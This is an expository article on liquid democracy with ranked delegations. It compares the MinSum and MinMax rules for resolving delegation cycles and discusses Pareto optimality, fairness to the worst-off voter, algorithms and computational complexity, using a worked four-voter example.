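# Pareto Optimality and Fairness to the Worst-Off in Resolving Delegated Votes

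## How ranked delegations are turned into votes

Liquid democracy is a voting system in which each person either votes directly on a question or delegates their vote to someone else, who may vote with it or delegate it onward. It falls between direct democracy, in which everybody is expected to study every question, and representative democracy, in which a fixed set of elected people make the decisions. The German Pirate Party has used it through software called LiquidFeedback, and Google has tested it on an internal social network (Colley, Grandi and Novaro, 2021, *Unravelling multi-agent ranked delegations*).

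In some versions, voters may rank several possible delegates, so that a backup can take over when the first choices form a cycle. Some voters must then settle for a lower choice, and a rule decides which ones. One natural rule minimizes how far voters fall down their rankings in total. Another protects whichever voter would fare worst. A result is Pareto optimal if no other available result would be better for somebody and worse for nobody, and a rule based only on the worst-off voter can fail even this modest standard. Efficiency and equity have long conflicted in the theory of collective choice, and delegated votes offer a small setting in which to measure how much of one a rule gives up for the other.

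### Onward delegation and lost votes

Suppose Alice delegates her vote to Bob, who passes it on to Claire together with his own. Claire's vote now counts three times. A delegated vote is passed on in this way until it reaches someone who votes directly, but *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations* (Brill, Delemazure and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways it can fail to get there. The path may end at a person who neither votes nor delegates, in which case every vote passed along it is wasted. Or it may lead into a delegation cycle, which is a circle of voters who each delegate to the next, so that none of them votes directly. Everyone in the cycle loses their vote, and so does anyone whose path leads into it, so two people who delegate to each other can waste the votes of a hundred others who delegated to one of them.

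*Circular Delegations* (Behrens, 2015), written by one of LiquidFeedback's developers, calls delegation cycles a "nonexistent problem" in that software. In LiquidFeedback, a delegation is a standing default, and casting a vote suspends it. As soon as one member of a cycle votes, the cycle is broken and everyone else's vote goes to that person.

*Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) builds a model around this reply. Each voter takes part in an election with some fixed probability and picks a default delegate for the times they stay away, hoping that the vote ends up with someone of similar views. Under mild assumptions, once no voter can gain by switching delegate, every connected group of two or more voters contains exactly one cycle. Cycles therefore result from sensible choices and not only from accidents. The votes in a cycle are lost only if all its members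 stay away at once, and how often that happens depends on how active they are. In the paper's example, three voters who take part in 80, 30 and 20 percent of elections form one cycle, and all three are absent in about 11 percent of elections (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8). Two other voters, who take part in 30 and 10 percent of elections, form a second cycle, and both are absent in 63 percent (0.7 × 0.9). The practitioners' reply therefore works well for cycles of active voters but rather badly for cycles of passive ones, the people delegation is supposed to help.

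### Where ranked backups came from

The proposal to rank delegates is about as old as the modern form of delegated voting. Ford (2002), in *Delegative Democracy*, argued for replacing mass elections with individually chosen transfers of votes. Tyrovolas, Constantinescu and Elkind (2023), in *Unravelling Expressive Delegations*, report that he also suggested several extensions, including letting voters rank more than one delegate. He suggested this partly because of the simplest cycle, in which Alice delegates to Bob and Bob to Alice.

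Kotsialou and Riley (2018), in *Incentivising Participation in Liquid Democracy with Breadth-First Delegation*, turned to ranked lists to deal with delegates who abstain. If a voter names only one delegate and that delegate abstains, the vote cannot go to anyone else. A ranked list provides alternatives, but there may then be several routes, and they showed that the rule for choosing among them can change who wins even when the ballots are the same. Suppose P would like to delegate to Q, or failing that to R. Q prefers T, or failing that S. T abstains, R votes yes and S votes no. One rule ("depth-first") tries every route through a voter's first choice before turning to the second, so P's vote goes through Q to S, and the result is three to one against. The rule that Kotsialou and Riley favour ("breadth-first") takes the shortest route, so P's vote goes straight to R, and the result is a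 tie at two each.

*Smart Voting* (Colley, Grandi and Novaro, 2020) added the requirement that every voter's list end in a direct vote, to be used if all their delegations fail. This guarantees that the delegations can always be resolved, because everybody can fall back on their own vote. It also requires a view from people who may have delegated to avoid forming one. Colley and her co-authors soften the requirement by allowing abstention as the final entry. Brill and colleagues considered it a demanding assumption and did without it in their 2021 paper.

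Behrens argued that any system of ranked delegations that respects voters' choices of delegate and has a few other properties that seem self-evident will either treat direct and delegating voters unequally or sometimes let extra support for an option count against it.

### How many votes a fallback saves

*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) reports simulations in which ranked lists with a final direct vote lose about 3 percent of votes, in conditions where a system with one delegate per voter loses up to 49 percent. These figures are correct, but they support a narrower conclusion than they seem to.

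The simulations start from real ballots in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. One set comes from 222 voters in the Swiss town of Aarau who had also filled in a survey, and twenty more come from elections in Warsaw, Amsterdam and Budapest. Nobody in these elections delegated, so the researchers made the less expert half of the voters delegate to a small group of experts, about a tenth of the electorate. They then had 30 percent of the experts fail to vote. These experts are chosen at random in one version, while another version selects those with the most delegations. A further version adds herding, the tendency to choose delegates who already look popular, which concentrates votes on fewer people.

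| Share of votes lost in Aarau when 30% of delegates fail | Random failures | Most popular delegates fail | Most popular fail, strong herding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 16.3% | 30.2% | 50.6% |
| Ranked delegates | 10.3% | 20.8% | 41.5% |
| Ranked delegates and a fallback vote | 2.7% | 2.7% | about 3% |

The 49 percent figure corresponds to the 50.6 percent in the top row but comes from five of the other elections. It occurs only when each voter names a single delegate, the most popular 30 percent of delegates are lost, and herding is at the top of the range that Li and Pournaras consider plausible. They took that range from other kinds of online network because nobody has measured herding in delegation.

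The experts in these runs do not delegate further, so no cycles can form, and the figures reflect only absent delegates. As Li and Pournaras point out, the 3 percent also follows largely from arithmetic. If every delegating voter has a fallback vote, only the failed experts' votes can be lost. Experts make up a tenth of the electorate and 30 percent of them fail, which gives 3 percent.

In the middle row, ranking without a fallback recovers about a third of what single delegation loses, and much less under strong herding. Longer lists recover more. When every delegating voter in Aarau names three experts, the loss without herding falls to 7.7 percent. But most of the recovery comes from the direct vote at the end of the list, and it shrinks in proportion as fewer people include one. Across the twenty other elections, the loss rises steadily from 3 percent when everyone includes a direct vote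 to 17.1 percent when nobody does.

There is little evidence on how people would fill in such lists in practice. Brill and co-authors knew of no real-world data on ranked delegations when they ran their experiments in 2021, so they generated rankings from social networks such as Facebook's.

### Ballots, levels and certificates

A ranked delegation ballot is a voter's ordered list of acceptable delegates, ending in a direct backup vote. A voter who wants to vote directly submits only the backup vote. Voters may not list themselves or list the same delegate twice.

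Colley and colleagues divide the election into four stages. Voters submit their ballots. The authority running the election checks that the ballots are valid. A procedure called unravelling then turns the lists into one plain vote per person, and all the difficulty is in this stage. Finally, an ordinary voting rule, such as simple majority, picks the winner from those votes without taking account of how each one came about.

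A voter's level is the position on their ballot of the entry actually used, so a voter who gets their first choice is at level 1. Counting from zero, as Tyrovolas and colleagues do, is sometimes more convenient. A voter's excess is their level minus one, which is the number of places they have had to move down. Total level and total excess rank the possible outcomes in the same order, because the two totals always differ by the number of voters.

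A certificate lists the level used for each voter. For four voters, (3,1,1,1) means the first voter gets their third choice and the other three get their first. Each voter can see from it which of their choices was used.

A certificate gives each voter a single level, which applies to every vote that passes through that voter. Depth-first delegation can break this rule. In a second example from Kotsialou and Riley, T no longer abstains but delegates to P, or to R if that fails. Q's own vote now goes to T, Q's first choice. T's vote travels through P to Q, cannot return to T, and so continues to S, Q's second choice. Q's ballot is therefore used at two levels at once, which would make it hard for Q to explain where the votes went.

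Some certificates are useless because they contain a cycle. A consistent certificate has no cycles, so every voter ends up with a vote. A certificate is consistent if the voters can be lined up so that each one either votes directly or copies somebody earlier in the line. Colley and her co-authors proved that all such line-ups for a given certificate produce the same votes, so a consistent certificate fully determines the outcome.

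A ballot entry can name a single delegate or be a function of several people's votes. In an example from *Smart Voting*, Alice is deciding with Bob, Carl and Diana whether to try a new restaurant. Her ballot is to vote with the majority of her three friends or, failing that, to vote yes. Once Bob and Carl have both voted yes, Alice's vote is yes whatever Diana thinks, so it can be settled before Diana's vote is known. Such ballots make circles harder to spot and undo. Tyrovolas and co-authors proved that finding the certificate with the smallest sum of levels becomes computationally hard as soon as ballots may contain any non-trivial function, although it stays fast with single delegates. The conflict between the total and the worst-off can arise even with single delegates.

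### Four voters and two ways out

Four people have to decide yes or no on a proposal. None of them votes directly as a first choice.

| Voter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Cal | own vote: yes |
| Ben | Ana | Cal | own vote: yes |
| Cal | Ana | Dee | own vote: yes |
| Dee | Ana | own vote: no | |

Giving everyone their first choice, (1,1,1,1), fails because Ana and Ben delegate to each other. Cal and Dee both delegate to Ana, so their votes end up in the same cycle. If each ballot could name only one delegate, all four votes would be lost and there would be no result.

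Moving one person down by one place does not help either. If Ana switches to Cal, the two delegate to each other, because Cal already delegates to Ana. If Ben switches to Cal, all three form a circle, with Ana delegating to Ben, Ben to Cal, and Cal to Ana. If only Cal or only Dee moves, Ana and Ben still delegate to each other.

One solution is (3,1,1,1). Ana uses her third choice, which is her own vote for yes. Ben, Cal and Dee use their first choice, which is to copy Ana, so all four votes are yes.

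Another is (1,2,2,2). Ana keeps her first choice, Ben. The other three drop to their second choices: Ben to Cal, Cal to Dee, and Dee to her own vote, which is no. Cal copies Dee's no, Ben copies Cal's, and Ana copies Ben's, so all four vote no.

The ballots allow 54 certificates, of which 36 are consistent. In another certificate, (1,3,1,1), Ben votes directly instead of Ana, and the result is again four votes for yes. The first two certificates are enough to show that the choice of certificate can turn a unanimous yes into a unanimous no, even when the ballots and the majority rule stay the same.

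A system has to choose somehow, and an arbitrary rule is easy to write. Li and Pournaras number the voters and, whenever there is a cycle, move its lowest-numbered member down to their next entry. If the four voters are numbered in alphabetical order, Ana moves first to Cal, which closes a new cycle, and then to her own vote. This gives (3,1,1,1), and yes wins. If they are numbered in reverse, Ben moves to Cal, then Cal to Dee, then Dee to her own vote. This gives (1,2,2,2), and no wins. The rule is good enough for their purposes, which were security and a count that anyone can repeat, but it is a poor reason to give the voters for the outcome.

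The backup votes, three for yes and one for no, don't show that the first result better reflects the voters' preferences either, because all four voters ranked their own vote last. Dee would rather follow Ana than vote no herself, and Ana would rather follow Ben or Cal than vote yes herself.

A rule could still choose between certificates by their levels, either minimizing the sum of the levels or minimizing the largest level. Minimizing the sum selects (3,1,1,1), which gives Ana her third choice and everyone else their first. Minimizing the largest level selects (1,2,2,2), which gives Ana her first choice and Ben, Cal and Dee their second.

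## Pareto optimality and minimising the sum of ranks

Li and Pournaras judged delegation systems by how many votes they lose and how accurate the results are. All 36 consistent certificates of the four-voter example give everybody a vote, so vote loss can't be used to choose among them. But their levels differ, and in most of them somebody ends up lower on their ballot than they need to. A rule should at least avoid those certificates.

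### Dominance between certificates

One certificate Pareto dominates another if it gives no voter a worse level and at least one voter a better level. Take (3,1,1,2), in which Ana votes yes herself, Ben and Cal copy her, and Dee casts her own vote for no. Dee's first choice was to copy Ana, which is possible here. If she does, her level improves from 2 to 1 and the other voters' levels stay the same, so (3,1,1,1) dominates (3,1,1,2).

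In (2,2,2,2), Dee votes no, Cal copies Dee, and Ana and Ben both copy Cal. This is wasteful because either Ana or Ben could have their first choice, though not both, since they would then be copying each other. Letting Ana copy Ben gives (1,2,2,2), and letting Ben copy Ana gives (2,1,2,2). Both dominate (2,2,2,2), but neither dominates the other, because Ana does better in the first and Ben in the second.

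The worst certificate is (3,3,3,2), in which all four vote directly. Each voter gets the last option on their ballot, so each of the other 35 consistent certificates dominates it.

A consistent certificate is Pareto optimal if no other consistent certificate dominates it. The comparison must exclude inconsistent certificates because (1,1,1,1), which gives nobody a vote, would otherwise dominate every other certificate.

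We can find the Pareto optimal certificates in the example by going through Ana's three choices. If she votes directly, everyone else can have their first choice, which gives (3,1,1,1). If she copies Ben, he can't copy her, so he must vote directly or copy Cal. If Ben votes directly, Cal and Dee keep their first choices, which gives (1,3,1,1). If he copies Cal, Cal can't copy Ana and must either copy Dee, which forces Dee to vote directly (1,2,2,2), or vote directly, which lets Dee copy Ana (1,2,3,1). If Ana copies Cal, Ben can keep his first choice, and Cal again has to copy Dee (2,1,2,2) or vote directly (2,1,3,1).

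| Certificate | Who votes directly | Result | Sum of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1,1,1) | Ana | four yes | 6 |
| (1,3,1,1) | Ben | four yes | 6 |
| (1,2,2,2) | Dee | four no | 7 |
| (2,1,2,2) | Dee | four no | 7 |
| (2,1,3,1) | Cal | four yes | 7 |
| (1,2,3,1) | Cal | four yes | 7 |

None of these six dominates another, and each of the other thirty is worse than one of them for somebody and better for nobody. So Pareto optimality rules out five sixths of the certificates, but both results are still possible, and any of the four voters could still decide for everybody.

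### Procedures that never go back

Colley and colleagues studied four quick procedures, which they call greedy, for filling in the votes. None of them reliably avoids dominated certificates.

The simplest procedure starts at level 1 and looks for entries it can settle immediately, either because they are direct votes or because they copy somebody whose vote is already known. If there are none, it tries level 2, then level 3. After settling any entries, it returns to level 1. In the four-voter example, it can settle nothing at level 1, so it moves to level 2 and settles Dee's direct vote. It still can't settle anything at level 1, so it returns to level 2, where Cal copies Dee. Ana's and Ben's level 1 entries still depend on each other, but at level 2 both can copy Cal. The procedure settles both at once and arrives at (2,2,2,2).

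A variant that settles one randomly chosen voter at a time does better here. Once Ana has copied Cal, the variant goes back to level 1, where Ben can now copy Ana. But Colley and colleagues show that the random versions also produce dominated certificates on some ballots. In one of their examples, which has four voters with ballots much like these, the fourth voter's only delegate is the first voter. The fourth voter has to vote directly at an early stage because no other entry is ready. The first voter's vote becomes known later, but the procedure never revisits a settled voter.

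They also found that none of the four procedures is always at least as good as another for every voter. They argue for greedy procedures because these run quickly on complicated ballots. When every entry names a single delegate, they recommend rules that optimize over the whole certificate.

### The smallest sum

MinSum is the most straightforward of these rules. It picks the consistent certificates with the smallest sum of levels. (Names vary in this literature. Brill and co-authors call a close relative BordaBranching, after the Borda count in ordinary elections, and use "MinSum" for a different rule.)

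In the example, giving everyone their first choice leaves a cycle, and so does moving any one voter to their second choice, so the smallest possible sum is 6. Two certificates have this sum, (3,1,1,1) and (1,3,1,1), and both result in four votes for yes.

MinSum changes little when voters fill in the simplest kind of ballot, where everyone who delegates names one delegate and gives abstention as their backup. MinSum breaks a cycle with the smallest possible increase in the sum of ranks by moving one member to abstention. Everyone else in the cycle copies the abstention, as does anyone whose delegations lead into it. The result is the same as if everyone in the cycle had lost their vote in the ordinary way, and Colley and colleagues prove that the greedy procedures also produce it. The choice of procedure starts to affect the votes when ballots are longer or when the backup is a vote for yes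 or no.

### Why a smallest sum is never dominated

Colley and colleagues prove by contradiction that every MinSum certificate is Pareto optimal, whatever the ballots.

1. Let c be a MinSum certificate, and suppose that another consistent certificate, c′, dominates it. Write cᵢ and c′ᵢ for the levels they give to voter i.
2. No voter has a worse level in c′, so c′ᵢ ≤ cᵢ for every voter i.
3. At least one voter, j, has a better level in c′, so c′ⱼ < cⱼ.
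4. Now add up the levels. Voter j makes the sum for c′ smaller, and no other voter can make up the difference, because nobody's level has gone up. The sum for c′ is therefore strictly smaller than the sum for c.
5. But c′ is consistent, and by assumption no consistent certificate has a smaller sum than c. This is a contradiction, so no such c′ exists.

The argument requires only a set of available certificates, each with a list of levels, so it holds regardless of how delegation works. It also covers ballots with entries such as "the majority of my three friends", even though MinSum is computationally hard for such ballots.

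The converse is false, because four of the six certificates in the table are Pareto optimal without having the smallest sum. The sum alone also can't distinguish wasteful certificates from the others. Of the nine consistent certificates in the example with a sum of 7, four are Pareto optimal and five, including (3,1,1,2), are not.

A Pareto optimal certificate can have a sum far above the minimum. Colley and colleagues give an example with 26 voters. One of them, the hub, wants to vote yes if any of the other 25 does. Its second and third choices are narrower versions of this instruction, and its fourth is a direct vote for yes. Each of the other 25 wants to copy the hub or, failing that, vote no. If the hub gets its first choice and the others vote no, the levels add up to 51. This is Pareto optimal, because if one of the 25 copied the hub, their votes would depend on each other. But if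 the hub gets its fourth choice, the others all get their first, and the sum is 29.

The proof also works if the levels are given any strictly increasing weights instead of 1, 2 and 3, so that a less preferred choice always weighs more. If c′ dominates c, then no voter's weight is larger in c′ than in c and at least one is smaller, so the weighted sum is smaller. Minimizing any such sum therefore gives a Pareto optimal certificate. The weights must increase strictly because if levels 1 and 2 had the same weight, moving a voter from level 2 to level 1 would leave the sum unchanged. The rule could then select a certificate that gives a voter their second choice even though they could have had their first without making anyone else worse off.

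When the same weights apply to every voter, however, some Pareto optimal certificates are not best under any set of weights. For example, (2,1,3,1) has one voter at level 3 and another at level 2, while (3,1,1,1) has one voter at level 3 and everyone else at level 1. All weights that rise with the level favor (3,1,1,1), so neither (2,1,3,1) nor (1,2,3,1) is ever best.

If the weights may differ from voter to voter, then for every Pareto optimal certificate there is a set of weights that selects it. These weights must impose a very large penalty when a voter falls below their level in that certificate and a small one when they are anywhere above it. This isn't much use in practice, since whoever set the weights would have to decide in advance which voters to favor.

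### Two meanings of efficiency

Colley and colleagues advise using MinSum when the outcome must be Pareto optimal and MinMax, which minimizes the largest level, when an egalitarian approach is required. This is reasonable for the two rules as they define them, because MinMax can return dominated certificates. But it makes Pareto optimality and protection of the worst-off look like alternatives, when a single certificate can achieve both. For example, the certificate (1,2,2,2) is Pareto optimal, and nobody falls below their second choice.

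The same is true for any set of ballots. We can start from a certificate whose largest level is as small as possible and, whenever another certificate dominates the current one, move to that one. No move raises any voter's level, so the largest level never rises. Each move lowers the sum of the levels and there are only finitely many certificates, so the moves must end at a certificate that is Pareto optimal and still protects the worst-off voter as well as possible.

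A certificate is totally efficient if it has the smallest possible sum of levels. The certificate with levels (1,2,2,2) is not, because its sum is 7 and the smallest is 6. Every certificate in the example with a sum of 6 puts someone at a level worse than 2, so total efficiency conflicts with fairness to the worst-off. Whether fairness requires giving up efficiency therefore depends on the kind of efficiency, since (1,2,2,2) is Pareto optimal even though its sum is one above the minimum.

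Total efficiency also rests on stronger assumptions than Pareto optimality. Pareto dominance compares Ana's level in one certificate only with her own level in another. Summing ranks counts a place lost by Ana the same as a place lost by Ben, and a drop from first to second choice the same as a drop from second to third. People who readily accept Pareto optimality may reasonably doubt one or both of these assumptions.

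### Finding the smallest sum

Checking every certificate is feasible with four voters, but not with thousands. If ten thousand voters each had three entries on their ballot, there would be 3 to the power of 10,000 certificates. Colley and colleagues avoid checking them all by turning the ballots into a network and using an algorithm that Jack Edmonds published in 1967.

Each voter is a point in a network, and one extra point, the root, stands for voting directly. Each entry on a voter's ballot becomes an arrow into that voter, either from the person they would copy or, for a direct vote, from the root. The arrow's weight is the entry's level. A consistent certificate is a choice of one arrow into each voter such that a path leads from the root to every voter. This structure is called an arborescence, and a MinSum certificate is an arborescence with the smallest total weight.

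The algorithm first gives every voter their entry with the smallest rank number. If this creates a cycle, the algorithm contracts it, treating its members as a single voter, and works out how much the sum of ranks would increase if one of them left. It repeats this until there are no cycles left, then expands the contracted cycles. It takes three passes on the four-voter example.

| Pass | Cheapest choice for each voter or group | Cycle that forms |
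|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana copies Ben, Ben copies Ana, Cal copies Ana, Dee copies Ana (cost 1 each) | Ana and Ben |
| 2 | Ana or Ben copies Cal (1 extra), Cal and Dee copy Ana | Ana, Ben and Cal |
| 3 | Ana or Ben votes directly (1 extra), Dee copies Ana | none |

After the first pass, either Ana or Ben has to leave their cycle. We compare the exits by how much they raise the voter's level. Switching from Ben to Cal takes Ana from level 1 to level 2, an increase of 1. Switching to her own vote takes her to level 3, an increase of 2. The increases are the same for Ben. The smallest increase therefore comes from switching to Cal, but Cal is copying Ana, so the three of them now form a cycle.

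In the third pass, this larger group needs an exit. Ana or Ben could vote directly, which costs 2 extra instead of the 1 extra for copying Cal, a difference of 1. Cal could copy Dee instead of Ana, which also costs 1 extra, or vote directly for 2 extra. There is a tie at 1. Suppose the algorithm takes Ana's direct vote, so that no cycle remains. (If it takes Cal's switch to Dee instead, all four form a cycle, and in one more pass the cheapest exit is again a direct vote by Ana or Ben.)

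Now the groups expand. Ana votes directly, so neither she nor Ben still needs to copy Cal, and Cal can keep copying Ana. Ben can also keep copying Ana, because she has left their original cycle. Dee copies Ana. The result is (3,1,1,1), whose ranks sum to 6. Choosing Ben's direct vote in the third pass instead gives (1,3,1,1).

In the second pass, the algorithm provisionally had Ana or Ben copy Cal, and in the third it withdrew that choice. The greedy procedures have no such step, and neither does the numbering rule that Li and Pournaras use, which moves voters down but never back up.

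Contracting a cycle is safe because every certificate uses exactly one entry from each ballot. Subtracting the same number from all the entries on Ana's ballot therefore lowers every certificate's total by that number, and the certificate with the lowest total stays the same. The algorithm can use this to bring everybody's best entry down to zero, so that every member of a cycle has a zero entry. One of them has to give it up for an entry that leads out of the cycle, but the others can keep theirs without adding to the total, so only the value of the exit entry matters.

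Colley and colleagues show that the running time grows at most in proportion to n(d + n), where n is the number of voters and d is the total number of delegations on all ballots. Tyrovolas and colleagues reduce this to n log n + m, where m counts every ballot entry, including direct votes, by using a faster implementation of the same algorithm that Gabow and co-authors published in 1986. For a million voters who each list five delegates, the older formula gives about six trillion and the newer one about 26 million. These figures omit constant factors, so they are not actual running times, but the difference is large enough to matter. There is little room for further improvement, because any method has to read all m entries.

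The algorithm can also test whether a given certificate is Pareto optimal. It cuts each ballot off just below the level that the certificate uses and finds the smallest sum on the shortened ballots. Every remaining certificate is at least as good for everybody as the original, so one with a smaller sum dominates it. If there is none, the original is Pareto optimal. For (2,2,2,2), the test deletes the third choices of Ana, Ben and Cal, and the smallest remaining sum is 7, from (1,2,2,2) or (2,1,2,2), so (2,2,2,2) is not Pareto optimal.

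### Levels, final votes and who bears the loss

Pareto optimality here concerns which entry on a voter's ballot the system uses, not whether the decision is good for that voter or anyone else.

Certificates that tie for the smallest sum of ranks can give opposite results, as an example from Colley and colleagues shows. Three of its five voters delegate to each other in a cycle, and the other two vote directly, one for yes and one for no. Moving any one of the three to their second choice breaks the cycle, so three certificates tie for the smallest sum, and all three are Pareto optimal. One voter in the cycle has the yes voter as second choice, and the other two have the no voter. The result is four to one for yes if the first of these moves, and four to one for no if either of the others does.

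Even at a good level, a voter's vote may not end up with somebody they trust. In (1,2,2,2), Ana copies Ben, who copies Cal, who copies Dee. Ana is at level 1, but Dee decides her vote, and Dee is on neither Ana's ballot nor Ben's. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that when a vote has passed through many people, the first voter may not agree with the person who finally casts it.

Suppose voters care about who finally casts their vote, and would rather vote themselves than leave it to someone they didn't list. By that measure, (3,1,1,1) is better than (1,2,2,2) for all four voters. Ana casts her own vote instead of having Dee cast it, and Ben, Cal and Dee all end up with Ana, their first choice. So a certificate can be Pareto optimal by levels but worse for every voter than another certificate by a different reasonable standard.

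How serious this is depends on what people mean when they delegate. If Ana trusts Ben to choose a good delegate as well as to vote well, she has no reason to mind where her vote goes after it reaches him, and her level is a fair measure of how well the system has treated her. Liquid democracy relies on this kind of trust, but the trust seems rather stretched in (1,2,2,2), where Ben and Cal are themselves using their second choices. Colley and colleagues describe a model by Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau in which voters do care where their votes end up, and may change their delegation if they disapprove of the person who finally votes for them. These changes may never end.

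Even if levels are the right measure, Pareto optimality ignores how the losses are distributed. It allows both (3,1,1,1), in which Ana bears the whole loss, and (1,2,2,2), in which the other three share it, and offers no way to choose between them. The economist Amartya Sen made this criticism of the Pareto standard in general, remarking in 1970 that a society could be Pareto optimal and still be perfectly disgusting. His Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen 1999), explains how economists came to rely on so weak a standard. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded them that comparing one person's gains with another's had no scientific basis. The Pareto criterion was attractive because it requires no such comparisons, but it "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues".

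Adding up the levels gives an answer when voters' interests conflict, but it doesn't deal with this criticism. As Sen points out about the utilitarian total, a sum is the same however it is distributed. MinSum chooses (3,1,1,1) over (1,2,2,2) because Ana loses two places and the other three would lose three between them, even though Ana bears her loss alone. If the same four people voted every week with the same ballots, Cal and Dee would get their first choice every time, and either Ana or Ben would get their third.

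## Minimising the worst rank any voter receives

MinMax would spare both Ana and Ben that third choice. It compares consistent certificates only by their largest level, which is the level of whichever voter has fallen furthest, and picks those where this level is smallest. The philosopher John Rawls is best known for the underlying idea that we should choose between arrangements by the position of the worst-off.

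In the four-voter example, the largest level can't be 1, because (1,1,1,1) contains a cycle, but it can be 2. Without third choices, the only direct vote on any ballot is Dee's vote for no, so Dee has to use it. Ana, Ben and Cal must then copy Dee, either directly or through each other. Only Cal lists her, as a second choice, so Cal and Dee must both be at level 2. Ana and Ben can each copy the other or copy Cal, as long as they don't both copy each other. That leaves (1,2,2,2), (2,1,2,2) and (2,2,2,2), which all give four votes for no.

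The certificate (2,2,2,2) is an odd one for a fairness rule to select, because the other two both dominate it.

### Ties below the maximum

The proof that MinSum certificates are Pareto optimal relies on the sum falling whenever one voter moves up and nobody moves down. The largest level, which MinMax minimises, falls only if every voter at that level moves up. When Ana goes from level 2 to level 1 in (2,2,2,2), Ben, Cal and Dee are still at level 2, so the two certificates tie under MinMax. Neither the levels of voters below the maximum nor the number of voters at the maximum affects the comparison.

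MinMax can select a dominated certificate, but at least one of the certificates it selects is always Pareto optimal. Moving to a dominating certificate never raises the largest level, so whenever MinMax selects a dominated certificate, it also selects every certificate that dominates it.

How much this matters depends on how a system chooses among the tied certificates. In the four-voter example the choice doesn't affect the votes, but it can make a large difference when each voter names one delegate and gives abstention as the backup. Suppose that 10 of 100 voters vote directly, 88 delegate to one of those ten, and the last two delegate to each other. At least one of the last two has to drop to abstention, so the largest level is 2. No ballot goes beyond level 2, so MinMax selects every consistent certificate, of which there are about 9 × 10²⁶. In one of them, all 90 delegating voters abstain.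 Colley and colleagues point out that this can happen even to voters who are nowhere near a cycle. Only two of the certificates are Pareto optimal. In each, one member of the pair abstains and the other 99 voters keep their first choice.

The 88 voters would have good reason to complain. *Characterizing Properties and Trade-offs of Centralized Delegation Mechanisms in Liquid Democracy* (Brubach, Ballarin and Nazeer, 2022) proposes a "right to top rank". Roughly, if a chain of first choices leads from a voter to somebody who votes directly, the vote should follow that chain. MinMax alone doesn't guarantee this right, but every Pareto optimal certificate satisfies it. Moving all the voters who have such a chain to level 1 can't create a cycle, and everyone else can keep their level, so a certificate that didn't give every voter with such a chain their first choice would be dominated.

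A simple fix is to find the smallest possible largest level, delete all entries beyond it, and run MinSum on the shortened ballots. The result is Pareto optimal, because any certificate that dominated it would also fit on the shortened ballots. In the four-voter example, this leaves (1,2,2,2) and (2,1,2,2).

The repair removes the waste, but unconnected voters can still worsen a group's outcome because MinMax depends only on the largest level. Suppose three strangers, Eve, Fay and Gus, join the electorate. Each lists the other two first and their own vote third, so at least one of them must end up at level 3. The lowest achievable maximum for all seven voters is now 3, so MinMax no longer restricts Ana's group. It would accept (3,3,3,2) for them, which every other consistent certificate dominates. Running MinSum afterwards prevents that, but it gives the group (3,1,1,1) or (1,3,1,1), so Ana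 or Ben is back at their third choice because the strangers joined. Leximin, which also minimises the number of voters at the worst level, would keep the whole group at level 2 or better.

### Admitting entries one level at a time

When every entry names a single delegate or is a direct vote, MinMax is even easier to compute than MinSum. Colley and colleagues admit everyone's first choices, then their second choices, and so on, stopping as soon as every voter can reach a direct vote by following admitted entries.

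| Levels admitted | Entries added | Voters who can reach a direct vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana copies Ben; Ben, Cal and Dee copy Ana | none |
| 1 and 2 | Ana and Ben copy Cal; Cal copies Dee; Dee votes no | all four |

When the algorithm admits only first choices, there is no direct vote to reach. The second choices include Dee's direct vote. Cal can reach it through Dee, and Ana and Ben can reach it through Cal, so the algorithm stops at level 2 without reading the third choices.

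Stopping there is correct for two reasons. If some voter can't reach a direct vote through the admitted entries, any certificate that uses only those entries leaves that voter's path in a cycle, so someone has to use a lower-ranked choice. If every voter can reach one, a search backward from the direct votes through the admitted entries can give each voter an entry that leads to someone already settled, which produces a consistent certificate within the limit.

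This last search can produce dominated certificates. Suppose it settles everyone who can copy Dee, then everyone who can copy those people, and so on. Cal copies Dee, Ana and Ben both copy Cal, and the result is (2,2,2,2). If the search instead follows each chain to its end before starting the next, it goes from Dee to Cal to Ana to Ben, so Ben copies Ana. This gives (2,1,2,2), which is Pareto optimal. The better result is partly luck, because both searches treat all admitted entries alike. On other ballots, following chains to the end can also give a voter their second choice when their first was available.

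The algorithm by Colley and co-authors repeats its check for every voter each time it admits a level, so its running time can grow with n²ℓ², where n is the number of voters and ℓ is the highest level on any ballot. Tyrovolas and colleagues avoid this repetition by keeping a list of the voters who can already reach a direct vote. When a newly admitted entry connects someone to that list, the algorithm adds them and checks only the voters who could copy them. The running time becomes proportional to n + m, where m is the total number of ballot entries. For a million voters who each list five delegates and a direct vote, the first formula gives 36 trillion and the second 7 million, ignoring constant factors.

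### Ballots that depend on several people's votes

Both rules become harder to compute when a ballot entry can depend on several votes, as in "yes if Ben or Cal votes yes". Colley and colleagues proved that both are NP-hard if voters may use any logical formula. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly on every input, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Tyrovolas and colleagues worked out which functions cause the difficulty. They considered monotonic functions, in which an additional yes from one of the people named can never turn the result from yes to no. This excludes instructions such as "the opposite of what Ben votes", which are also open to manipulation. If a large party's supporters all delegated to the opposite of a prominent opponent's vote, the opponent could win their votes by voting insincerely.

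The two basic monotonic functions are OR, which gives yes if at least one of the people named votes yes, and AND, which gives yes only if all of them do.

| Functions allowed besides single delegates and direct votes | MinSum | MinMax |
|---|---|---|
| None | fast | fast |
| ORs only | NP-hard | fast |
| ANDs only | NP-hard | fast |
| Both ORs and ANDs | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Majority of three | NP-hard | NP-hard |

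The last row follows from the one above it. Once one of three people has voted yes, a majority needs only one more yes, so the instruction becomes an OR of the other two. If one has voted no instead, it becomes an AND of the other two. Tyrovolas and co-authors show that a similar reduction works for every other monotonic function, so their results leave no cases open.

MinMax stays easy with ORs alone because a yes can only help. For a given limit on the levels, the algorithm first assigns yes to everyone who has a direct vote for yes within the limit. It then repeatedly assigns yes to anyone with an entry within the limit that names a yes voter, whatever the other people named in it do. The remaining voters can't get a yes, so the algorithm gives them their direct votes for no where these are within the limit, and then settles anyone who has an entry naming only people already settled. If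 any voters are left, no consistent certificate exists within the limit, and the limit has to rise.

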